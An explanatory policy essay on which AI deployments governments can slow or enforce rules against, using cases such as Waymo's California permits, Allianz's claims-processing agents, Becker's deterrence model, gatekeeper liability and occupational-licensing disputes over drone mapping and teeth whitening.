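# Which AI deployments governments can slow, and which escape regulation inside firms

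## What it means for a government to slow an AI deployment

Governments can delay, restrict or forbid some uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless taxis, while others, such as its use in insurance claims, begin without any public authority knowing. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, needs permission from two state agencies before it can sell rides in a new area of California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. According to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV approved one expansion on November 21, 2025, and the Commission's staff approved it on August 14, 2026, almost nine months later.

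In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz began using seven AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks on their own, to process claims for spoiled food in Australia. The agents check the customer's cover and the weather, look for signs of fraud, calculate a payment and write a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The project went live in under 100 days. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an internal governance process but mentions no application to a regulator. Insurers do have supervisors, but nothing suggests that one had to approve the agents first.

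### Deployment, diffusion and the inside of a firm

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, rather than building or testing it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy over time, as distinct from what the technology can do. A government here means any public authority that can make or enforce rules, from a national ministry to a city's taxi regulator. Governments influence diffusion by acting on deployments.

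A government slows an AI deployment only if, without its rule, the use would have come sooner, spread wider or needed fewer people. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same industry without the rule, and other things also limit how fast AI spreads. In slides hosted by the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists learning curves, safety and organisational change as limits on diffusion, alongside laws and norms. He compares AI to the electrification of factories, which paid off only once firms had reorganised around it. So when hospitals or law firms adopt AI slowly, the law may have little to do with it.

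A public-facing deployment, such as a robotaxi or a therapy chatbot, serves people outside the organisation that runs it. Internal automation is a firm's use of AI to do its own work, such as accounting, coding or claims handling. Allianz's claims desk is a borderline case, since customers file the claims and receive the money. It still counts as internal automation because the customer is buying insurance, and the AI agents do work that clerks used to do out of the customer's sight.

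Internal deployment is narrower and covers only an AI developer's use of its own model, often an unreleased one, inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be doing useful work there, which separates internal deployment from development. For example, the AI company Anthropic deploys its model Claude internally when it uses Claude to write the company's code, whereas an insurer that buys access to a model to process claims is doing internal automation.

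An insurer's use of AI in its own office and a developer's internal use of its own model both happen out of public view, but they are different cases. An insurer that buys its AI depends on a supplier, so a government that cannot see into the insurer's office might still act on the company that sells the model. A developer using its own model has no such supplier. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, while millions of firms could automate their paperwork. The worries about the insurer concern jobs and the fair treatment of customers. Kwon and Casper worry about a developer that runs its most capable system with fewer safeguards than customers get, and uses it to speed up the building of the next one.

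Statutes do not use these words uniformly. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the largest AI models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation), so a developer that keeps a model to itself never deploys it. Separate provisions require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Whether a rule covers internal deployment can therefore depend on how it defines "deploy".

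### Four things a rule can do to a use

Prior approval rules delay a use by design, because the activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. Waymo waited six and a half months for the Commission to answer its application. Two earlier applications of the same type, in 2024 and 2025, took about six and eight weeks, so the length of the wait depends on more than the rule. In 2026 the Commission's staff asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and what happens to riders when the service breaks down.

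Some economists regard delay as valuable in itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models mathematically a dangerous technology that nobody can undo once it exists. People in the model learn about the danger both by pushing the technology further and by letting time pass. Pushing further is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting has a drawback because people are impatient. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the evidence turns out badly. The paper proves that a regulator can rely on adaptive speed limits, which it revises as it learns, whatever the firm's preferences and however the firm learns. It also proves that no other mechanism is both this robust and one that the regulator would still want to follow later. The paper leaves open how a regulator would monitor firms and enforce the limits, which is the hard part for any use inside a firm.

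A rule can also allow a use but limit its location or scale. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, six days after three of them drove into a construction zone, but still let them carry passengers on city streets. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) adds that Waymo also suspended its commercial freeway rides in every other market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. A federal exemption of July 30, 2026 lets Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, deploy up to 2,500 of its purpose-built vehicles a year, according to the trade newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. The exemption loosened regulation despite the cap, since federal vehicle rules would otherwise have kept Zoox's vehicle out of commercial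 service.

A government can also slow a deployment by requiring a person to be involved. One of the permits that the California Public Utilities Commission issues lets a company charge for rides in a self-driving car only if a safety driver is in the vehicle. This doesn't change how well the car drives, but the company still has to pay a driver, which removes much of the reason to automate. Companies also keep people involved by choice, but they can reverse those policies themselves. Allianz says that it never automates the decision to pay a food-spoilage claim in Australia. In Germany, it processed 49.7% of its pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

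Finally, a rule can move a use elsewhere. Waymo operates in ten other US cities but not in New York, and *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes its exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. New Yorkers go without the service, but the country as a whole may not have fewer robotaxis, because a company with a limited fleet may send the cars to Dallas or Denver instead. A city can therefore keep a service out entirely and have almost no effect on its national spread. But Waymo might have gone to those ten cities anyway, in which case New York's refusal moved no cars elsewhere and only removed one market.

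### How law reserves a role for people

Attaching a human to a use covers a good deal of variety. The policy analyst Will Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, distinguishes five ways in which American law does it:

- It can settle who may act. An occupational licence makes it unlawful to do defined work without a government's approval, and therapists, for instance, need one.
- It can settle who must be present. Freight trains in the United States must carry two crew members, where European countries have gone down to one.
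- It can settle who decides. An AI system may summarise all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- It can settle who controls the machine. Commercial aircraft often fly themselves, and must still have a pilot and a copilot.
- It can settle who bears responsibility. Corporate officers have to certify their company's regulatory filings.

Rinehart offers the list in reply to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who imagined a world in which everybody has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart argues that such a lawyer would be of limited use if a human attorney must still file the motion. He considers the licence the strongest form of exclusion because a machine cannot qualify for one.

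The five differ in how much work they keep for people. A licence reserves a whole activity, while certification reserves only the signature, so software could prepare every figure in a filing and the officer who signed it would still comply. They also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to open at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation, which any shopper can check by counting. A doctor's review of software's output is harder to check, because outsiders can't measure how carefully the doctor weighed the evidence before agreeing.

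According to Rinehart, about a fifth of American jobs require a formal certification. Regulation may also keep machines out of some of the rest, since rules on presence, decision or responsibility can apply to unlicensed work. He does not estimate how much work those rules cover or measure how far any of the five has held a technology back. He would need both figures to support his conclusion that the political system's answers will determine how deeply AI transforms the economy.

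### An argument in four steps

Waymo's wait and Allianz's quick start suggest a general argument:

1. Governments can slow what they can see and must permit.
2. Public-facing deployments are visible and need permission.
3. Internal automation is neither visible nor subject to permission.
4. So governments can slow public-facing uses, and internal ones mostly escape.

As worded, premise 1 supports only half of the conclusion. The other half, that internal uses escape, requires that governments can slow *only* uses that they can see and that need their permission. If "internal ones" is meant to include internal deployment, premise 3 must also hold for AI developers, not just insurers, and that requires separate evidence.

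A case would count against premise 1 if an authority saw a use, controlled the permit and still could not hold the use back. San Diego comes close. Its transit agency, which regulates taxis, protested against Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block trolley tracks, that taxi businesses would suffer, and that local governments had no say. The agency had no permit to withhold, and the Commission's staff set the protest aside because they had authority only to decide whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. This is fairly weak evidence against the premise, since the Commission can rewrite its requirements in a separate proceeding. It does show that "must permit" gives officials little power to slow a deployment if they have to approve every complete application. Cases in which firms held back an AI tool that needed no permit, because they feared a lawsuit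 or a penalty after the fact, would count against the stronger, "only" version of the premise.

Public-facing AI that reaches people without anyone's approval would weaken Premise 2. The obvious candidate is a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice to anyone with a browser. A deployment that qualifies for an easier permit would also weaken it. Tesla sells rides in California under a standard charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company holds, and a Commission official has said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there. According to Road to Autonomy, this permit carries none of the safety reporting or quarterly filings that Waymo faces. Tesla's rides are visible and need permission, but that permission has very little to do with the software.

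Rules or institutions that expose or delay firms' internal work would count against premise 3. Allianz also provides some evidence of this kind. In July 2026 its travel insurance and assistance unit, Allianz Partners, announced that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 of its more than 22,000 jobs, all in Europe, and cited AI as a reason. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) quotes the unit's chief executive on six months of negotiation with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European firms. A company that has to negotiate with its staff cannot keep the consequences of automation secret. But the talks covered the terms on which people would leave, and they don't show whether the councils could have refused the software.

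Rinehart also counts seven US states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions. These laws apply to claims desks even though no permit is involved. If insurers in those states staff their claims desks differently from insurers elsewhere, premise 3 is wrong about an important kind of office, and premise 1 is wrong if it is read as an "only" claim.

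Kwon and Casper give the best case for premise 3 on internal deployment. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors all notice a product on the market, but they don't see a model that stays inside the company, so regulators learn only what the company chooses to tell them. California's quarterly summaries are a partial but weak exception, because the developer writes them and the law provides no independent check on their contents.

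The conclusion could fail even if all three premises held. A government might have every power it needs over public-facing uses and still approve them as fast as companies apply. Internal automation might escape every rule and still spread slowly, for the organisational reasons that Narayanan lists. Testing the conclusion would require comparing the pace of adoption under different rules, ideally for the same tool, such as an AI system that drafts documents in both a law firm and the unlicensed back office of a bank.

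## What makes a rule enforceable against an AI deployment

Detecting an AI use and requiring a permit for it help a government only if the firm would rather obey than risk punishment. The standard account of that choice is economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people break a law if they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses.

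### The arithmetic of deterrence

Let Y be the gain from an offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment, expressed in money. With probability p the offender ends up with Y − f, and otherwise keeps all of Y. The average result is

p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf

Breaking a rule is profitable on average when a firm's gain from breaking it instead of obeying it is greater than the fine multiplied by the probability of being fined. To deter the firm, the fine has to exceed that gain divided by the probability.

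Suppose a city requires companies to get a permit before using certain AI systems. One company runs driverless shuttles, and another uses AI to process invoices in its back office. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Driverless shuttles | Office automation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from ignoring the rule | $2 million | $2 million |
| Yearly chance that the city catches and fines the company | 80% | 2% |
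| Expected cost of a $5 million fine | $4 million | $100,000 |
| Average result of ignoring the rule | $2 million loss | $1.9 million gain |
| Fine needed to deter the company | over $2.5 million | over $100 million |

Both companies gain the same amount by breaking the rule and face the same fine. Anyone can photograph a shuttle, so its operator is better off obeying. The other company uses its AI inside an office, where violations are harder to see, so it can treat the fine as a minor business expense. To deter that company, the city would need a fine 40 times as large as the one needed to deter the shuttle operator.

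Large fines can replace inspections only up to the amount a company can pay. Catching offenders uses up police and court time, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy is therefore to cut the chance of catching them to nearly zero and raise the fine to compensate. But a company with $40 million in assets can't pay a $100 million fine, so threatening it with one has no more effect than threatening it with $40 million. To deter that company, the city would have to raise its chance of catching it above 5%.

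The result also depends on how offenders feel about risk. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and the studies of seven felonies he cites usually found the same. In his model, this means the offenders like risk. Companies may well be more cautious than burglars, in which case a fine somewhat below $100 million would be enough for the office, though it would still have to be far larger than the fine for the shuttles.

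### Why prior approval changes the sum

Becker's p covers at least two steps, since someone has to notice the activity and the authority then has to prove that it broke the rule. Proof can be very hard when a rule penalises only harm, because the city might have to show that the shuttle's software caused an injury or that the invoice system cheated a supplier. If the city can prove harm in one in ten of the cases it notices, the chance of a fine falls from 80% to 8% for the shuttles and from 2% to 0.2% for the office. The fine needed to deter them then rises to $25 million for the shuttles and $1 billion for the office.

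Under prior approval, the city has to show only that the company was operating without a permit, which brings the required fines back down to $2.5 million and $100 million. The permit requirement lowers both fines by the same factor, but it doesn't help the city notice violations, so the city still has practically no way to enforce the rule against the office unless the company applies voluntarily.

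A permit also gives the authority something to take away, as when California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways. Losing a permit means losing the revenue that came with it, so the penalty grows with the business, while a fixed fine matters less as the business grows. Prior approval also makes delay hurt the company, which earns nothing until it has supplied the evidence that the authority wants. Without that requirement, a company that is already operating benefits from each month an investigation drags on.

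To gain these advantages, the authority has to examine harmless applications along with dangerous ones, and it needs grounds to refuse an application.

### Third parties who can refuse to take part

A government can also enforce a rule through people who are not breaking it. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop a fraud that no inspector has noticed. Likewise, an insurer could refuse to cover a driverless fleet that has no permit, or a bank could refuse to handle its payments. The government could then supervise a few insurers and banks instead of looking for every operator.

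A court can do something similar, although it is a public body and faces no liability. If it rejects any filing that lacks a licensed lawyer's signature, software alone can't take a case to court. The filing desk is a chokepoint, a point that an activity must pass through and where a government can block it or set conditions on it. A letter to a landlord doesn't go through the filing desk, so the signature rule doesn't affect software that only drafts one.

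Kraakman didn't recommend this strategy everywhere. According to Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006), he set four criteria:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty can deter it.
2. Private gatekeepers lack adequate incentives of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
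4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Office automation could meet the first criterion if it did serious harm, since a $100 million fine is hardly practicable. The third is harder to meet. If one software supplier turns a firm away, the firm can go to another or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's continuing consent. Chips and cloud services might be better chokepoints because fewer companies supply them.

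Copyright law shows what happens when the third criterion is not met. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain writes that the decision had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. Newer file-sharing programs often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. An AI model running on a firm's own computers poses the same problem.

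The fourth criterion depends on what the gatekeeper has to find out. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away based on a simple test, and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. Checking for a permit is a bouncer's job, and an insurer could do it in minutes. Finding out whether a client's claims software treats customers fairly would take a chaperone with access to the client's files. Prior approval therefore makes gatekeepers easier to use and violations easier to prove.

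Gatekeepers may also prefer not to know what their users are doing. In 1991 an American court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor of what its users posted, and so not liable for defamation that it had no reason to know about. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy screened its users' messages, though the court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode that decision in 1996, but gatekeepers have the same reason to be less diligent wherever diligence increases their liability.

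Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists related weaknesses. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to police, and they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. When several work on one transaction, gaps can open between them. Tuch favours a proposal, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, that would require gatekeepers to report their suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. But he sees a dilemma in how much immunity to give. Broad immunity would leave a gatekeeper little reason to keep checking after it files a report, while narrow immunity would make reporting just another burden.

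*Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) adds that enforcers treat corporate wrongdoers more leniently when those companies relied on outside experts. It argues that enforcers should be lenient only if the experts face a meaningful threat of liability or at least some transparency. The same concern applies to an auditor whom an employer pays to check its hiring software, as under New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

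### The Danish tax experiment

The clearest evidence on how outside information affects enforcement comes from income tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

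In the Danish study, evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, reports to the tax authority, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reports. Because third parties report most income in Denmark, the overall evasion rate was modest. The earlier audits and the threatening letters both had significant effects on the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected the income that third parties reported, because there was hardly any evasion to deter.

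This fits Becker's formula well. A taxpayer who hides a salary that the employer has already reported will almost certainly get caught, so p is close to one without any audit. When nobody else reports the income, p depends on how many auditors the government employs and whom they visit. A robotaxi is like a reported salary, because passengers, police officers and rival drivers all produce evidence of it. An insurer's claims software is more like income that nobody else reports, because the insurer holds the records.

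The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and the letters but not the kind of income people had, and self-employed people may differ from employees in ways that also affect their honesty. The audits measured only the evasion that auditors found, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income was probably higher. The taxpayers were also individuals, while most firms that automate office work have managers, lawyers and staff who might object.

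The study also found that higher marginal tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other changes in behaviour. Companies can likewise avoid a stricter AI rule legally by arranging a use so that the rule doesn't apply. Tesla's use of a limousine-type permit in California looks more like avoidance than evasion, so a higher fine would not stop it.

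### Five conditions for enforcement

These works suggest a test for whether a government can enforce a rule against an AI deployment. None of them proposes it, and cases from medicine, law or transport could show that it is wrong. A rule should be easier to enforce the more of the following conditions hold:

1. **The operator needs permission beforehand.** The authority can then act on the missing permit and doesn't have to prove harm.
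2. **Outsiders can see the activity.** This raises p without more inspectors, as third-party reporting does in Denmark.
3. **The authority can reach a responsible party.** A fine has no effect on a company that has no assets or staff where the authority has power. A gatekeeper within reach, such as an insurer or a bank, can sometimes stand in for the operator.
4. **Users have few substitutes.** The substitutes that matter are other AI systems that the rule doesn't cover. If a city bans robotaxis, riders take taxis with human drivers and the ban has worked. If a government bans a therapy chatbot, its users may ask a general-purpose chatbot the same questions.
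5. **Someone has a motive to object, and an authority has the staff to act.** Evidence that nobody passes on doesn't raise p, and neither does a complaint that nobody has time to investigate.

Waymo in California meets all five conditions. It needs permits, its cars are on public streets, and it is a known company with a lot to lose. Its riders can't switch to an unregulated robotaxi, although Tesla's lighter permit weakens this condition. Taxi businesses have a reason to complain, and two agencies have staff assigned to the subject.

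Allianz's food-spoilage agents in Australia do much worse overall, though not on every condition. Allianz appears not to have needed permission, customers can't see which steps the software performs, and the company could probably replace one AI model with another. But a government can reach Allianz very easily, more easily than it can reach a small foreign company that offers legal advice through a website. Anybody can see that website, but the government may have nobody to fine.

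Counting how many conditions a deployment meets would therefore be misleading. San Diego's transit agency could see Waymo's cars and had a motive to object, but it had no permit to withhold, and its protest failed. The test would be weakened if a rule succeeded against hidden office software even though the firms were the only source of information, or if a deployment that met all five conditions spread unchecked after a government tried to stop it.

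### Compliance without the threat of a fine

Many companies obey the law without calculating their chances of getting caught. They also care about their customers, their reputation and the risk of a lawsuit, so they might follow a rule even if the authority could never detect a violation. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* refers to many theoretical and empirical analyses suggesting that large corporations are easier to govern than small ones, because they are more visible and have more to lose from punitive damages and a bad reputation. Waymo suspended its freeway rides both in California and elsewhere, which fits this view. So does Allianz's policy of having an employee decide whether to pay a food-spoilage claim.

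Becker's formula can account for part of this objection, because a lawsuit or a scandal is another kind of penalty with its own probability. Plaintiffs can often force a company to hand over internal documents, giving courts information about the firm that many regulators lack. But people have to suspect a problem before they sue, and customers are unlikely to sue over a software error if they don't know that software handled their claim.

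Norms are harder to account for. Becker treats "law-abidingness" as a separate influence on offending, and a firm with enough of it will follow a rule that nobody could enforce. The Danish results suggest that norms aren't usually that strong. Danes presumably had the same moral obligation to declare all their income, but evasion was close to zero only where someone else had reported it.

The objection is still largely right about big companies. An insurer with a regulator, a well-known brand and thousands of employees who could report violations would probably obey a clear permit rule for claims software, even with only a 2% chance of a fine. Australia seems to have had no such rule for Allianz to evade. For companies of this size, the lack of a permit requirement may explain why their AI escapes regulation better than the difficulty of seeing inside the office does. Legislators could add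 a requirement, but they would then need enough officials to read the applications. Small firms have less to lose and attract less attention, so the same rule would probably miss many of them.

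## Occupational licensing and what it controls

Occupational licensing applies prior approval to workers. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, compare it with two weaker rules:

- Licensing makes it unlawful to do the work without first demonstrating competence, usually in an exam.
- Certification protects a job title. Anyone may do the work, but only people who meet the requirements may use the title.
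- Registration requires workers to notify the government that they are practising, without setting any qualifications.

Of these, only licensing can keep AI out of an occupation. If a US state certified bookkeepers but didn't license them, a company could sell software that kept its customers' books, as long as it didn't call the software a certified bookkeeper. Rinehart points out that a machine can't qualify for a licence, so a company can't get its software approved the way Waymo got its permits.

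### How many workers hold a licence

In 2025, 21.6% of employed people in the United States, or about 35 million, held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

Other estimates reach a quarter or more, mainly because they count different things. The Bureau surveys households and counts people who report a government licence. Adding those who hold only a certificate from a private body brings its figure to 24%. Other researchers count jobs that legally require a licence. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) cites estimates that state licensing covered 25% of US jobs by the early 2010s, and that local and federal rules brought the total to 29%. Carollo and colleagues, using a database of licensing laws going back to 1870, put coverage at just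 over 20%, up from about 5% in 1950. They warn against comparing coverage directly with the number of licence holders, since a former teacher who works in sales may still hold a teaching licence.

The national average hides large differences between occupations, as the Bureau's figures show.

| Occupation group | Workers holding a licence, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
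| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 17.3% |
| Transportation and material moving | 15.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

Software like Allianz's claims agents mostly does the kind of work near the bottom of this table. A licensing law can't slow its deployment if the clerks it replaces never needed a licence.

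### Effects on wages, jobs and quality

According to R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026), the average American licence requires 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees. Economists can measure the effects of these requirements because US states license different jobs. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't, and Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana doesn't.

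Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used survey data on 624,723 workers in 483 occupations to check whether pay and employment were unusual in states where an unusually large share of an occupation held licences. They compared that share with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. They estimate that moving an occupation from no licensing to full licensing raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduces employment by 29%.

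Kleiner and Soltas use people's choices to estimate who gains from licensing. Because workers leave licensed occupations, they infer that higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of training. Customers are willing to pay more for licensed work, but this offsets only about 80% of the price increase. Licensing reduces the value an occupation creates by about 12%, and workers bear about 70% of that loss.

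These numbers depend on the assumption that it is otherwise arbitrary which US states license an occupation. They also leave out harm to third parties, such as passers-by at a badly run construction site. Most importantly for AI, they don't apply directly to doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed group for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extending that pattern to universally licensed occupations, they estimate that licensing raises willingness to pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile in those occupations. This extrapolation goes beyond their data, but it is a good reason not to apply the 12% loss to medicine.

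The main argument for licensing is that customers often can't judge what they are buying. The OECD calls professional services "credence goods" because the average buyer can't easily assess their quality even after the purchase. A patient who recovers, for example, may not know whether the treatment helped. Without licensing, poorly trained providers could undercut good ones, and the good ones would have less reason to train. Carollo and colleagues found some support for this argument in the US, where states were more likely to license occupations in which mistakes have serious consequences for consumers, and licensed them earlier.

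Direct evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed. *Appendix C*, a table of earlier research from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against licensing, includes a study of complaints about real estate agents that found no effect, another about brokers that found a positive effect, and a mixed result for dentists. In *Freeing Workers to Work*, the economist Jeffrey Miron (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. That conclusion may be too strong for the riskiest occupations, where a comparison group is hard to find.

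Licensing makes human work scarcer and more expensive, which probably makes AI software that does part of the work more valuable. It also stops outsiders from lawfully selling the software's work as a substitute. Licensing could therefore speed up automation by licence holders while blocking automation by everyone else. This is a conjecture, because Kleiner and Soltas did not study technology.

### How professions obtain licences

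Workers in an occupation often want it licensed, since newcomers bear most of the cost. Carollo and colleagues tested this using the dates on which professional associations formed in each US state, for nine occupations including accountants, lawyers and nurses. Within five years of an association's founding, the probability that the state regulated the occupation rose by about 20 percentage points. They saw no sign that regulation was already becoming more likely just beforehand. The exception was civil engineers, whose national society initially opposed licensing and whose associations had no visible effect when founded.

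Between 1870 and 1940, US states were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought more competitors into it. AI that lets outsiders do professional work might provoke a similar response, although workers may find it easier to organise against rival workers than against a tool that many of them use.

New licences would arrive slowly, however. In the early 20th century, rules that at least half of US states eventually adopted took an average of about 35 years to reach 25 states. After 1950, they took roughly half as long. AI is spreading much faster, so existing licences will probably matter more than any that professions win in response, especially since legislatures seldom repeal licences.

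### Offering a service and using a tool

Existing licences control who may offer a service to the public, but rarely which tools licence holders use. Accountants didn't need a licensing board's permission to replace paper ledgers with spreadsheets, and a surveyor who buys better mapping software doesn't need a new licence.

Lovén (2026) writes in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that a licensed doctor must still prescribe and a licensed engineer must still sign off on a bridge, but AI increasingly helps produce the diagnosis or contract review that the professional approves. Lovén argues that licensing rules provide no way to state what a credential certifies when its holder did not produce the substance of the work.

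A surveying firm might have one licensed owner and nine unlicensed assistants. If software can do the assistants' work, the owner can dismiss all nine and keep signing the maps, so the licensing law protects one job out of ten. The owner is also no longer limited by how fast the assistants draw. If drawing a map takes an hour and checking one takes ten minutes, the owner can sign six maps in the time it used to take to draw one.

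The licence still limits the tool indirectly. A board can discipline a surveyor for negligence, so a careful surveyor won't sign maps from software that makes frequent mistakes. How much this slows automation depends on how long a responsible check takes and whether anyone could tell if the surveyor skipped it. Some newer laws go beyond ordinary licensing and restrict the tool itself, such as the bans on AI therapy in several US states.

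### North Carolina's surveyors and the drone

Michael Jones ran a one-man drone photography business in North Carolina. His website offered orthomosaic maps, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (2024). Software assembles these maps from many overlapping aerial photographs so that customers can measure distances and volumes. North Carolina's definition of land surveying includes mapping from aerial photographs. To get a surveyor's licence, someone with only a high school diploma needs five character references, at least two exams, and nine years of experience under a licensed surveyor, or seven years plus an apprenticeship.

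The surveying board sent Jones a letter in December 2018 telling him it was investigating him. He added a disclaimer to his website, but the board wrote again in June 2019 to tell him he was breaking the law. He then stopped developing the mapping business. It isn't clear whether he had ever sold an orthomosaic map, and the board never had to fine him. The Institute for Justice, which represented him, reports that the board has sent similar letters to at least half a dozen drone companies since 2018.

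Jones sued, arguing that a map is information and that the First Amendment's protection of speech therefore covers his right to sell one. The court held that the law mainly regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally, because a wrong measurement can have legal and economic consequences for customers and their neighbours. The board therefore had to show only that the rule reasonably fit a substantial public interest, and could do so without specific evidence. The same court had earlier struck down Charleston's licence requirement for tour guides, whose talks carry no such consequences. According to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*, the Supreme Court declined on April 20, 2026, to hear Jones's appeal.

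The board won without restricting the drone or the software. A licensed surveyor could have flown the same drone and sold the same map. Jones could have made the map himself as that surveyor's employee, because the law lets unlicensed people do surveying work under a licence holder's "responsible charge". The dispute was about maps for customers, and the court did not consider a construction company that maps its own site with its own drone. That use is closer to internal automation, and a board would be less likely to notice it.

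Other courts have limited boards' power more. Mississippi's surveying board tried to stop Vizaline, a company that made maps for banks, but gave up after a different appeals court ruled that licensing rules are not automatically exempt from the First Amendment. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, about a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) reports that the Court voted 8–1 to apply its most demanding test to the law as it affected talk therapy.

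The drone ruling in Jones's case probably survives *Chiles*, because it concerned who may sell a map, while *Chiles* concerned what a licensed counsellor may say. But chatbots produce words, so a company that sells one could argue that a licensing board is regulating its speech. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect medical regulation well beyond conversion therapy.

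### North Carolina's dentists and the whitening kiosks

North Carolina's dental board had less success with the same kind of letter. Dentists there began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 spas and salons offered the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, according to McClatchy, and the board told the new providers to stop. Mintz (2015) counts 47 cease-and-desist letters. The board also targeted the supply of whitening products by writing to their manufacturers, as Faegre Drinker notes.

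The board had six dentists, a dental hygienist and one consumer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, treated the letters as an unlawful attempt to exclude competitors. It ordered the board to stop telling non-dentists that they couldn't whiten teeth. The board replied that competition law didn't apply to it because it was a public agency.

The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 2015 by six votes to three. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* explains that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune from competition law only if its restriction follows a clearly expressed policy of the US state and the state actively supervises it. North Carolina's law didn't mention whitening, and nobody outside the board had supervised the letters.

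The ruling limits boards that act without state supervision, but North Carolina's legislature could still define teeth whitening as dentistry and have an independent official review the board's decisions. Practitioners have a strong motive to report cheaper competitors, which helps enforcement but also makes their decisions as board members legally suspect.

The wording of the licensing law therefore matters a lot for AI. A law written before chatbots existed may not mention them, just as the dental law didn't mention whitening. A practitioner-run board that sends letters on its own authority under such a law risks a competition case. A definition as broad as North Carolina's definition of surveying can cover a technology its drafters may never have considered. The surveying board didn't face a competition claim in the drone case, so that ruling doesn't settle whether its letters would have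 survived one.

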